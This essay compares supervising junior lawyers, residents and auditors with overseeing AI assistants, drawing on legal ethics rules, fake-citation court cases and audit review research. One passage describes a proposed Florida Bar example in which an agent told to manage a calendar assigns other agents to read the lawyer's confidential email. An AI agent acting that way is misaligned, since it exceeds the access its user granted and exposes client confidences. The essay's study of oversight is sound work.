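# Lessons from supervising junior professionals for overseeing capable AI assistants

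## Why professions supervise juniors, and how far AI assistants resemble them

In professional supervision, a qualified supervisor answers for work that someone else has done. Law, medicine and auditing all depend on it. A junior associate at a law firm drafts a contract and a partner approves it. In the US, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) treats patients under a senior doctor, the attending physician. A first-year auditor tests a client's invoices and a manager reviews the results. These juniors do work with real consequences that their profession would not yet let them do alone.

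Professionals now give some of the work they would give juniors to AI assistants, meaning systems built on a general AI model that draft, decide or act on a professional's behalf. One natural proposal is to supervise these assistants like juniors. AI developers also make the comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", its term for a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Whether the comparison helps a supervisor depends on what supervision is for and what its methods assume about the person being supervised.

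### What supervision is for

Supervision protects the client, trains the junior and establishes who is accountable for the work. The *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), which the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets for US residency programs, include all three purposes. According to ACGME, supervision gives patients safe and effective care and develops the skills that residents need for unsupervised practice. Each patient must also have an identifiable attending physician who is accountable for the care. ACGME describes the attending as "ultimately responsible", but adds that every physician, including residents, shares responsibility for their own part in the care.

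The first two purposes conflict. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* (Wiese, Kilty and Bennett, 2018) reviews 90 empirical papers on how trainee doctors and their seniors interact during ordinary work. It describes two extremes of supervisor, the micromanager and the minimalist. Micromanagers hand over very little, so their trainees become frustrated and arrive at independent practice badly prepared. Minimalists leave trainees almost alone, and those trainees practice unsafely and worry that nobody will notice what they cannot do. Supervisors who extend trust also take a risk, because they may have to answer for an accident involving the trainee. Sixty-seven of the 90 papers were qualitative, so the review is better evidence of how supervision works than of how many errors it prevents.

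A hospital accepts slower work and some added risk from residents partly because it wants qualified doctors a few years later. It has no such reason to accept an AI assistant's mistakes, so only the value of the assistant's current work can justify giving it more freedom.

Training also gives supervisors information about the trainee. Wiese and colleagues found that supervisors first rely on a new trainee's stage of training and on reports from others, then replace these with their own observations. They use that knowledge when deciding whether to entrust a task to the trainee. A professional who sees only an AI assistant's finished output will have to get equivalent knowledge another way.

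### When supervisors check, and from how close

Supervisors can check work at different times and in different amounts. Prospective review means checking each piece of work before it takes effect. Retrospective review means checking work soon after it takes effect, often while there is still time to correct mistakes. Sampling review means checking only a selection of the work, before or after it takes effect.

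ACGME instead classifies supervision by how close the supervisor is during the work. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is physically with the resident during the key portions of the patient interaction, or follows the care live by video or similar means. Under indirect supervision, the physician is not watching but is immediately available to give guidance and step in. Under oversight, the physician reviews the care afterward and gives feedback. The table gives an example of each arrangement in the three professions. ACGME writes only for medicine, so the law-firm and audit examples in the last three rows are analogies.

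| Arrangement | Hospital | Law firm | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective review | An attending approves a discharge plan before the patient leaves | A partner reads a brief before the firm files it | A manager reviews the file before the firm issues its opinion |
| Retrospective review | A radiologist rereads in the morning the scans a resident reported overnight | A partner reads on Friday the routine letters an associate sent that week | A second partner goes through the file just after the opinion is out |
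| Sampling review | A department rechecks one in twenty of a resident's reports | A partner checks 50 of the 1,000 documents an associate marked irrelevant | A manager repeats ten of a junior's 200 invoice tests |
| Direct supervision | An attending stands at the table during the main steps of an operation | A partner sits in on a witness interview | A senior auditor walks the warehouse with the junior during a stock count |
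| Indirect supervision | A resident admits a patient while the attending is elsewhere in the building | The associate interviews alone, with the partner next door | The junior counts alone, with the senior on site |
| Oversight | A resident runs a clinic and the attending discusses the cases afterward | The partner reads the interview note and comments on it | The senior goes through the count sheets the next day |

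A partner doing prospective review of a finished brief, even a careful one, has not seen the associate decide which cases to leave out, whereas a partner who sits in on an interview sees the associate's choices as they are made. This difference is larger when an AI assistant produces the brief in four minutes, because a person can watch hardly any of the process at that speed.

Under ACGME rules, first-year residents start under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision must reflect the resident's training and ability and the complexity and acuity of the patient's condition. ACGME expects supervision to loosen as a resident gains experience, even for the same condition or procedure, but allows supervisors to tighten it again when a case is urgent or unusually risky. Residents must know the limits of their authority, and each program must specify when they have to contact a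 supervisor. Wiese and colleagues likewise describe supervision as two-way, with the supervisor's decision to trust working together with the trainee's readiness to ask for help. Researchers have studied the trainee's part less. Of the papers reviewed, 31 contributed to the account of trust and 17 to the account of asking for help.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a similar ladder for AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as browsing the web or running code. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work, and the agent helps on request. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out long stretches of work, and the user comments on it but may have no way to take over directly.

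Levels of autonomy for AI agents resemble the stages of residency, but different people set them. In a hospital, faculty decide how much responsibility to give a particular resident with a particular patient. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that an agent's developer makes, separate from how capable the agent is. They correctly note that a very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action. But the developer makes that decision for a whole class of uses, and is usually not the professional accountable for the individual case.

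### What AI assistants can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its "time horizon," which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. They do less well on work that calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and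 its staff judged none good enough to use. The best model was "borderline above the bar" on that task, but a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR had only a few judgment tasks, so the speed of improvement on them is hard to estimate.

Supervisors can rely more on the growth rate of these time horizons than on their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon also means that the model fails half the tasks of that length, and few partners would let an associate with that failure rate work unsupervised. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used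 data from inside OpenAI and Google to examine horizons at 80% success instead. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer.

AI assistants' performance is also uneven across kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) includes OpenAI figures showing that agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. Supervisors of people can usually assume that a junior who can do a hard task can do an easier one. For example, a resident who manages a complicated admission can probably manage a simple one. The evidence on AI assistants gives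 much less support for that assumption.

### The argument from analogy

The case for treating AI assistants as juniors can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. A professional answers for work that he or she did not do.
2. The professional cannot redo all of that work.
3. Professions have workable methods for answering for work under these conditions.
4. Those methods depend on features of the junior that AI assistants share.
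5. Therefore the same methods will work for AI assistants.

The first premise describes existing practice, which written supervision rules require of lawyers. The second is nearly arithmetic, since a supervisor who redid everything would save nothing by delegating. The third is true if "workable" does not mean "reliable under any load". Wiese and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by the UK's General Medical Council in which one in three supervisors said they lacked the time for their educational role. Trainees who reported heavy workloads were also more likely to feel forced to work beyond their competence. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the methods work only up to some amount of work per supervisor. An assistant could exceed that amount by producing far more than a junior does, even if it resembled a junior in every other way.

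The fourth premise is the contested one. At least four features are at issue.

**Improvement through correction.** Residency programs gradually loosen supervision on the assumption that residents improve when attending physicians correct them. An AI assistant can follow a correction within a task, and its developer may later release a better model, but neither is the same as a trainee maturing under a supervisor who knows what has changed.

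Accountability and conscientiousness were among the traits that led supervisors to trust a trainee in the studies Wiese and colleagues reviewed. A junior has a license, a reputation and a career to lose, and so has a reason to be careful even when no one is looking. An AI assistant has none of these. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but that depends on the product's overall record and only slightly on how the assistant handles one client's contract.

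**Honesty about limits.** Indirect supervision works only if the junior notices trouble and calls the supervisor. Wiese and colleagues cite seven studies for awareness of one's own limits, more than for any other trait on their list, and they name overconfidence as a reason for supervisors to withhold trust. The corresponding behavior in an AI assistant is escalation, which means handing a case to a human because the assistant is uncertain or the case is outside its remit. Developers can build this in, but Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably detect that a decision depends on the user's preferences, so that it can pause.

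Professions supervise juniors partly because juniors are less skilled than their supervisors. A partner's review of an associate's brief is valuable largely because the partner could have written a better one. METR's results on coding and optimization cast doubt on the assumption that the supervisor is more skilled than an AI assistant for some work, but its results on judgment suggest the assumption still holds for other work. The same assistant may be better than its supervisor at one part of an assignment and worse at the next.

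Professions already supervise some people who lack one of these features, which gives the analogy some support. Hospitals employ temporary doctors, for example, even though a doctor who leaves after two weeks will not improve through the attending's corrections. But supervision works less well when a feature is missing. ACGME requires supervisory assignments long enough for faculty to assess each resident, and Wiese and colleagues found that fragmented working patterns damage learning between supervisor and trainee. An AI assistant may also lack several of these features at once, which professions have had little reason to plan for.

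The fourth premise should be assessed separately for each method of supervision, because the methods do not all depend on the same features. Sampling review can work even when a junior has nothing at stake and cannot improve, if the reviewer can recognize errors and the sample resembles the rest of the work. Indirect supervision depends heavily on the junior's honesty about their limits. Supervision can be gradually reduced only if the junior improves or, failing that, performs steadily enough for past results to predict later ones. Prospective review by an expert works only if the expert can judge the work.

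## Who answers for work done by someone else

When a junior's work goes wrong, a supervisor can be responsible in three ways. A partner may answer for poor supervision, such as never looking at a new associate's drafts. The partner may also answer for the associate's act, as if the partner had committed it. And the partner or the firm may have to pay for the harm. Each can apply without the others. For example, a firm may owe a client compensation for a missed deadline even though the partner supervised the associate well and broke no professional rule.

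US legal ethics rules distinguish these senses, and courts have already decided who answers for false material that AI produced. Law therefore shows most clearly how responsibility works when the helper is an AI assistant.

### The Model Rules on supervision

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. According to Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), the ABA issued the rules in 1983 and nearly every state has since adopted some version. A lawyer who breaks them can face discipline, up to losing their license.

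Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who supervise other lawyers. Paragraph (a) requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" that its lawyers follow the rules. Official comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers*, which tracks the ABA's version, give examples such as systems for finding conflicts of interest, tracking deadlines, accounting for clients' money and supervising inexperienced lawyers. A small firm of experienced lawyers can usually manage with informal supervision and a periodic review, while a large firm may need more.

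Paragraph (b) applies to the direct supervisor, who must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer conforms to the rules. Both paragraphs concern the supervisor's own conduct, and neither requires the supervisor to guarantee the other lawyer's compliance. A partner who sensibly trains and checks an associate has complied, even if the associate then lies to a judge.

Paragraph (c) of the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1* makes a lawyer responsible for another lawyer's violation only under narrow conditions. A lawyer is responsible after ordering the violation, or after ratifying it "with knowledge of the specific conduct". Partners and direct supervisors are also responsible if they learn of the violation while they can still avoid or reduce its consequences, and fail to take reasonable remedial action. The Kansas comments give the example of a supervisor who learns that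 a subordinate misled the other side in a negotiation. Both then have a duty to correct the false impression.

Paragraph (c) therefore does not cover a supervisor who neither ordered nor knew of the violation. The Texas comments, in *Law Firms and Associations*, also rule out "vicarious disciplinary liability", meaning discipline for someone else's fault. Supervisors face discipline only for their own knowing actions or failures to act. But according to the Kansas comments, a junior's misconduct can reveal that the supervisor breached paragraph (b), even when paragraph (c) does not apply.

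The rules leave it to other areas of law to decide who pays. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer supervised them carefully. Richmond cites a 1994 Illinois decision recognizing that a lawyer can be sued for malpractice over a paralegal's conduct.

Paragraph (a) of Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer* holds lawyers to the rules even when they act on someone else's direction. Having acted on orders may still help show that the subordinate lacked the knowledge that would make the conduct a violation. Paragraph (b) makes one exception, under which a subordinate commits no violation by following "a supervisory lawyer's reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty."

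The Maryland comment, in *Md. R. Att'y 19-305.2*, explains the reason for this protection. Someone has to decide arguable questions, such as whether two clients' interests conflict, and that is ordinarily the supervisor. If a question has only one reasonable answer, both lawyers have the same duty and are equally responsible for fulfilling it. *The Silliest Rule of Professional Conduct*, an essay on Rule 5.2(b), argues that the protection applies so rarely that it is hard even to invent an example, and that, in any case, subordinates should not escape liability for following unethical instructions.

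The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* (2022) extends the structure of Rule 5.1 to helpers who are not lawyers, such as paralegals, secretaries and investigators. The Model Rules do not bind these helpers, so Rule 5.3 instead requires the lawyers who manage or directly supervise them to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. A lawyer is responsible for a helper's conduct that would violate the Rules if a lawyer did it, under the same conditions as in Rule 5.1: the lawyer ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or had supervisory or managerial authority and knew of it in time to act but did not.

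### From "assistants" to "assistance"

In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". In *Who supervises the system?*, a November 2026 column in the ABA's magazine, Meyers and Adler write that the ABA anticipated part of the shift to AI with this revision, since the revised comments also covered services that depend on technology.

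ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* reported that the ABA responded to outsourcing by changing the comments to its rules but not the rules' operative text. The new comment, included in Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, covers a lawyer who hires an investigator, pays a company to build a document database, sends papers out for scanning or stores client information with an internet service. How much care the lawyer must take depends on the provider's education, experience and reputation, the kind of service, and the arrangements for confidentiality. If the client chose the provider, the lawyer and client should ordinarily agree on who will monitor it.

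The new title makes it easier to apply Rule 5.3 to AI, but an AI assistant still fits the rule's purpose better than its wording, which refers to "a nonlawyer" and "the person's conduct". A scanning company has employees whose conduct a lawyer can ask about. When an AI assistant drafts a letter, the only people on the provider's side are the developer's staff, who normally have no part in writing it.

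### How much checking the ABA expects

The ABA applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. On supervision, the opinion mostly treats AI as something that supervised people use. Managers must set clear policies on which uses the firm permits. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that the firm's lawyers and nonlawyers meet their professional obligations when they use AI, and must see that they are trained. The opinion also applies the ABA's earlier advice on outsourcing, so lawyers should look into how an AI provider protects client information.

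Under ABA Opinion 512, the right amount of independent verification depends on the tool and the task. The opinion in effect accepts sampling for some work. It gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large number of long contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of the documents and found them accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read the rest. But for court filings, lawyers must review AI output, including the citations, and correct any errors before they file.

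Because this standard is flexible, Rule 5.2(b) may apply more often. Suppose a partner tells an associate to check 100 of 2,000 AI-written contract summaries. Whether 100 is enough is an arguable question of professional duty, so the rule should protect an associate who follows a reasonable instruction if an unchecked summary turns out to be wrong. It would not protect an associate who followed an instruction to file a brief without looking up its citations, because no reasonable lawyer could defend that instruction.

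### Guidance on AI agents in late 2026

Opinion 512 predates the widespread use of AI agents in legal work, and bar associations have since been issuing guidance to cover it. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31, 2026. One aim of the guidelines is to keep legal decisions "in human hands", according to Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026). They do not amend New York's rules of conduct, according to Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026). The same article reports that lawyers should bill for checking AI's work but not for the time it saved, so supervising an AI assistant need not be unpaid work.

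The New York guidelines on supervision follow the order of the Model Rules, with separate guidelines for managers, direct supervisors of lawyers, and subordinate lawyers. The next guideline covers nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems together, which groups software with the helpers that Rule 5.3 already covers. But "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act" has its own guideline. The drafters evidently thought that systems able to act raise supervision questions that a general guideline on nonlawyer help would not cover.

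The Florida Bar is considering an advisory opinion that says AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). Under the proposal, lawyers should also tell clients when an AI program is communicating with them and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer. A Florida Bar ethics committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

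An example in the Florida proposal shows why agents are harder to supervise than a chatbot. A lawyer asks an agent to manage a calendar, and the agent could then assign other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas. Software could end up reading confidential correspondence because of an instruction about a calendar. A secretary given the same instruction would probably ask before reading the lawyer's email.

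Meyers and Adler, of the law firm Akerman, generalize from this kind of case. They argue that the legal profession built its supervision rules for people and for tools with a limited function, and that an AI agent is neither. It has "no license to lose or judgment to train", but it acts across a whole workflow with a degree of autonomy that the Model Rules do not squarely address. In their view, the lawyer's task is now to supervise "a system of delegated decisions" rather than to check an answer.

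The State Bar of California has reached a similar position. Its *Generative AI Practical Guidance* makes lawyers fully responsible for any AI-assisted work product. Under the guidance, the more autonomy an AI system has, the more important it is for the lawyer to set up supervisory controls and ways to verify its work. Mohebbi and Brewer's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* also reports to the bar on adding AI to California's binding rules. A New York City Bar committee wants such a change nationally, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

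Florida's list of forbidden tasks and California's sliding scale reflect different ideas of what supervision can achieve. Under Florida's approach, a lawyer must do some work personally, however good the supervision is. English courts have faced the same issue with human staff in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, which concerned whether a law firm's unqualified employee may conduct litigation under a solicitor's supervision or may only support a solicitor who conducts it. The High Court took the narrower view in September 2025, and an appeal followed. Under the broader view, the solicitor may delegate the tasks but remains responsible for them. The statute in *Mazur* concerns people, so the case does not decide what an AI assistant may do. But if unqualified staff may not conduct litigation even under supervision, it would be hard to justify letting an AI agent do so.

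### A brief that nobody checked

The following example tests all three rules. An associate drafts a brief with an AI assistant, which invents several of the cases it cites. The associate does not look them up, and the partner signs and files the brief without reading it. A week later, opposing counsel points out that the cases do not exist. The table shows how the rules apply to each person.

| Who | Ground of responsibility | Likely result |
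|---|---|---|
| Associate | Rule 5.2(a) | Answers for the failure to check, whatever the partner did |
| Associate | Rule 5.2(b) | No protection, because citing invented cases is not arguable |
| Partner | Rule 5.1(b) | Probably in breach, unless other safeguards made it reasonable not to read the brief |
| Partner | Rule 5.1(c), before the warning | Not responsible for the associate's violation, having neither ordered it nor known of it |
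| Partner | Rule 5.1(c), after the warning | Responsible if the partner fails to correct the brief |
| Partner | Signature on a court filing | Answers directly for what the brief contains |
| Firm's managers | Rule 5.1(a) | Depends on the firm's policies, training and checks |
| Firm | Civil liability | May have to compensate the client |

Under Rule 5.1(c), a partner who signs a brief ratifies an associate's misconduct only if the partner knows of the specific conduct. A partner who spotted invented cases in the brief and filed it anyway would answer for the associate's violation, but one who signed without reading it would not. Taken alone, Rule 5.1(c) therefore gives supervisors a reason not to check the work.

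Court rules on signatures largely remove that advantage for filings. State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch* describes a recent Florida rule under which a lawyer who signs a pleading thereby represents that he or she has verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced. The partner then answers for a false statement of his or her own, and the associate's violation no longer matters. A letter of advice or a contract may carry no such certification. For that work, the main disciplinary risk of an unread sign-off is Rule 5.1(b), with its looser standard of reasonable efforts. (How many errors the partner would have caught by reading is a separate matter.)

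### How courts have divided the blame

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, concerned a similar failure with the roles reversed. Lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm, drafted two motions and sent them to the two partners he reported to, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves used ChatGPT to find supporting cases and added them without checking. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors in the new text but filed the motions without looking up the citations. Five citations across the two motions were false.

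Cranford told the court that he did not typically check citations his supervisors added. That habit makes sense if the senior lawyer is the more reliable one and review is designed to catch juniors' mistakes. But once the partner was pasting in AI output, the only other person who saw it before filing was a subordinate who was not used to questioning what the partner added.

Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Cranford, Reeves and Lunsford for making false statements to the court, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She wrote that the modest fines and reprimands common in earlier cases had not deterred lawyers. Lunsford comes closest to the partner who signs work without reading it. He led the practice group, and his name was on both motions. He said he had taken no part in drafting or filing the first. Cranford said he had sent Lunsford the second for final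 approval and received no changes.

However, the judge released two other lawyers whose names appeared in the signature blocks, so a name on the document did not by itself settle who was responsible. Cranford said he had included one of the two, Lynette Potter, by mistake.

She also released the firm. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she found Butler Snow "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". Her reasoning resembles Rule 5.1(a), which requires managers to take reasonable measures but not to guarantee results. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that she also cited the firm's repeated warnings and controls as a reason a fine and reprimand would not be enough for the individual lawyers. Reeves had admitted that he knew of the firm's AI policy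 and did not follow it.

In the English case of *Ayinde*, a homeless man brought a claim against a London council. Haringey Law Centre represented him, with a solicitor supervising a paralegal, and instructed a barrister, who signed written grounds that cited five cases that did not exist. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that Mr Justice Ritchie referred both the barrister, who was very junior, and the law centre to their regulators, and ordered them to pay wasted costs. A wasted costs order makes lawyers pay for expense that their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused another party.

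The judge made the orders even though he could not determine whether AI had produced the false citations. He especially criticised the solicitors for calling them "minor citation errors" after the other side had raised the problem. In the terms of Rule 5.1(c), those solicitors had been warned and had not corrected the problem.

A higher panel of the High Court of Justice then considered *Ayinde* with a second case of false citations, and *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) set out the duty in general terms. Lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or rely on someone else's. The court considered this no different from the duty of a lawyer who relies on a trainee solicitor's work or an internet search. It also described the freely available AI tools of mid-2025 as incapable of reliable legal research, but the duty to check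 does not depend on that assessment.

The High Court tied punishments partly to what the lawyer knew. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires a lawyer to know that the material is false or to lack an honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough. Referral to a regulator requires no such knowledge, and the court expects it to be the usual response to false citations. New Law Journal (2025) reports that the court decided against contempt proceedings for the lawyers in either case.

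The High Court also called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone providing legal services understands their duties when using AI. At future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether they have done so. This requires more than a written policy, since Butler Snow had one and Reeves ignored it.

### Is an AI assistant just another nonlawyer assistant?

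The simplest way to fit AI into these rules is to treat it as another nonlawyer assistant under Rule 5.3. Critics raise three objections of unequal strength: unlike a human assistant, an AI cannot be disciplined, cannot refuse, and cannot answer questions about what happened.

Of these objections, the lack of professional discipline is the weakest when the AI assistant is compared with a paralegal. Under the Kansas comments to Rule 5.3, lawyers should adjust their supervision because nonlawyers "are not subject to professional discipline". A bar association cannot discipline a secretary or a piece of software. A firm can dismiss a careless secretary or stop using a bad product, but only the secretary has a personal reason to avoid being replaced. The objection is much stronger when the AI assistant does an associate's work. The junior barrister in *Ayinde* had to answer to a regulator, which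 an AI assistant cannot do.

Junior lawyers can protect clients from bad supervisors by refusing improper orders or reporting them. Rule 5.2(a) depends on a subordinate's ability to refuse, and some firms let junior lawyers refer ethical problems confidentially to a designated senior partner. AI assistants also decline some requests, but they do so because of their developers' training and policies. They owe no professional duty to the court or the client, and a firm cannot count on one to report a partner who tells it to leave out an unfavorable case. A firm could program an assistant to make such reports, but the partners would control the system supervising them.

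*Johnson v. Dunn* shows the value of being able to question people. From five lawyers' statements and a hearing at which they spoke, the court learned who added each citation and on which day, what Reeves had searched for, and that Cranford could see Reeves's changes marked in one motion but not in the other. A log of an AI assistant's instructions and drafts could supply much of this, perhaps more accurately than memory, but it does not show whether anyone had reason to doubt a citation. Asking the assistant whether a case is real only produces another answer that someone has to check. A paralegal who claims to have read the case could also be lying, but would be taking a personal risk.

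The reply to all three objections is that the lawyer bears the duty, whoever or whatever helped. The High Court's comparison strongly supports this, because it put a trainee and an internet search in the same sentence, although nobody can discipline or cross-examine a search engine. Mr Justice Ritchie's orders did not depend on how the false citations arose. Techdirt reaches the same conclusion. It accepts that an AI that became truly autonomous might one day take the bar exam and answer to clients itself, but says that until then lawyers "remain fully accountable".

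The reply works for court filings, because someone always signs them, but it is less complete elsewhere, at least in the US. Suppose that a lawyer tests an AI agent, limits its permissions, and checks a sensible share of its letters. One unchecked letter misstates a settlement offer to the other side. The lawyer satisfied Rule 5.3(b) by making reasonable efforts, and Rule 5.3(c) does not apply because the lawyer did not know about the letter. An associate who had written the letter would still answer for the error if it broke a rule, but because an agent wrote it, a regulator may have nobody to discipline.

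That gap already exists for letters that paralegals write. It grows when AI assistants take over work from associates, who do answer for what they produce. The Kansas comments to Rule 5.3 narrow it by providing that lawyers "should be responsible" for their assistants' work product, and California's guidance on AI is firmer, but neither changes the conditions in Rule 5.3(c). The gap is smaller in England. The High Court summarizes the solicitors' conduct rules as leaving a solicitor accountable for work that others do on the solicitor's behalf, and its summary includes no requirement that the solicitor knew what they did.

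Liability for harm may also work differently with an AI assistant. A client who sues over a paralegal's mistake can rely on the principle that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. An AI assistant is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong, so the client may have to show that the lawyer or firm was negligent in choosing, instructing or checking it. A lawyer who did all three carefully could have a defense that the paralegal's employer would not. Courts could remove this difference by treating an AI assistant's output as the firm's own work, as the client probably does.

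Even where the lawyer clearly answers for an AI assistant's work, what counts as reasonable supervision is still an open question. The comments to Rule 5.3 tell lawyers to consider an outside helper's education, experience and reputation, none of which applies neatly to an AI assistant. Its nearest equivalent to experience is a record of results on the firm's own kind of work. The firm has to collect that record, which may stop being a good guide when the developer replaces the model. A lawyer can reasonably rely on 20 years of good references when hiring an investigator, but has to test an AI assistant released last month to find out how well it works.

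## What a sign-off is worth

A partner who signs a court filing is responsible for what it says, whether or not they read it. The signature shows a client who is responsible, but it is much weaker evidence that the filing is correct. How likely the filing is to be correct depends on how often the drafter makes mistakes and how many of them the partner finds. Some of the best evidence on reviewers comes from auditing, where researchers have planted errors in files since at least the 1990s and counted how many the reviewers notice.

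### What a signature certifies

A signature can certify at least four things about a piece of work.

| What the signature certifies | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The work is right | An engineer certifies that a beam will carry its load | How the engineer knows |
| Someone checked the work | A manager initials a junior's invoice tests after reading them | Whether the manager missed anything |
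| The team followed the process | A senior auditor ticks every step in the audit plan | Whether the steps were enough |
| The signer accepts the blame | A partner signs a brief without reading it | Whether the brief is any good |

Work can be right even when the process was poor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, has reported a deficiency rate of 46% in its inspections of audits, which its chair called "unacceptably high". But *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. Both can be true because inspectors look largely at whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. An auditor who skips a test will still give the right opinion if the client's accounts were sound.

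Clients probably take a signature to mean that the work is right, but a supervisor who has not redone the work can usually vouch only for how it was done and checked. With an AI assistant, even the checking can be doubtful, because an approval log records who accepted an action and when, but not whether that person understood it.

### Counting the errors that escape

The catch rate is the share of the errors in reviewed work that the reviewer finds. With it, a firm can work out how many errors get past a sign-off:

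errors that escape = volume × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI assistant drafts 1,000 documents, 5% of them contain a serious error, and the partner who reviews them catches 60% of those errors. Then 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 20 documents go out with a serious error. (This assumes that each faulty document has one serious error and that the partner corrects every error found.)

Without the review, 50 faulty documents would have gone out. The review raised the share of sound documents from 95% to 98%. Most of the sound documents were already sound before the review, though a client who sees the 98% figure might credit the partner for them.

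A better assistant does not help clients if the reviewer's catch rate falls far enough. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 2.5%, and the partner, finding errors less often, relaxes and catches only 20% of them. The number of errors that escape is still 20 (1,000 × 0.025 × 0.80), but corrections fall from 30 to 5. A firm that tracked only corrections would wrongly conclude that its clients were getting much better work.

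A firm normally knows only the volume and has to estimate the formula's other two quantities, the error rate and the catch rate. Reviewers' impressions are a poor guide to what share of errors they catch. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that audit reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about errors, and that senior auditors were no better calibrated than junior staff.

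### What audit reviewers catch

Auditors record their tests and conclusions in workpapers, which more senior auditors then review. In a typical experiment, researchers write workpapers for an imaginary client, plant errors in them and ask auditors to review the file. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), summarizing this research in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, report that reviewers rarely found more than 50% of the planted errors, even in highly simplified files. The best result they mention is 75%, for specialists looking at errors common in their own industry. A 60% catch rate is therefore good by the standards of these experiments.

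The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. A mechanical error is a wrong calculation or a miscopied number. A conceptual error is a misapplied procedure or a misread result, such as stopping work when a test result called for more. Ramsay found in 1994 that audit managers were better at catching conceptual errors, while the seniors below them were better at catching mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one level down, with seniors catching more conceptual errors and staff auditors catching more mechanical ones. When the researchers combined the results of individual reviewers into pairs, a senior and a staff auditor did better than two seniors or two staff auditors.

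Junior reviewers can therefore add something to a superior's review, but this depends on knowing the field. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, found that managers and seniors caught different errors only when they worked within their industry specialization. Outside it, they were not effective at finding errors. Even within it, real teams caught fewer mechanical errors than people working alone did when the researchers combined their findings.

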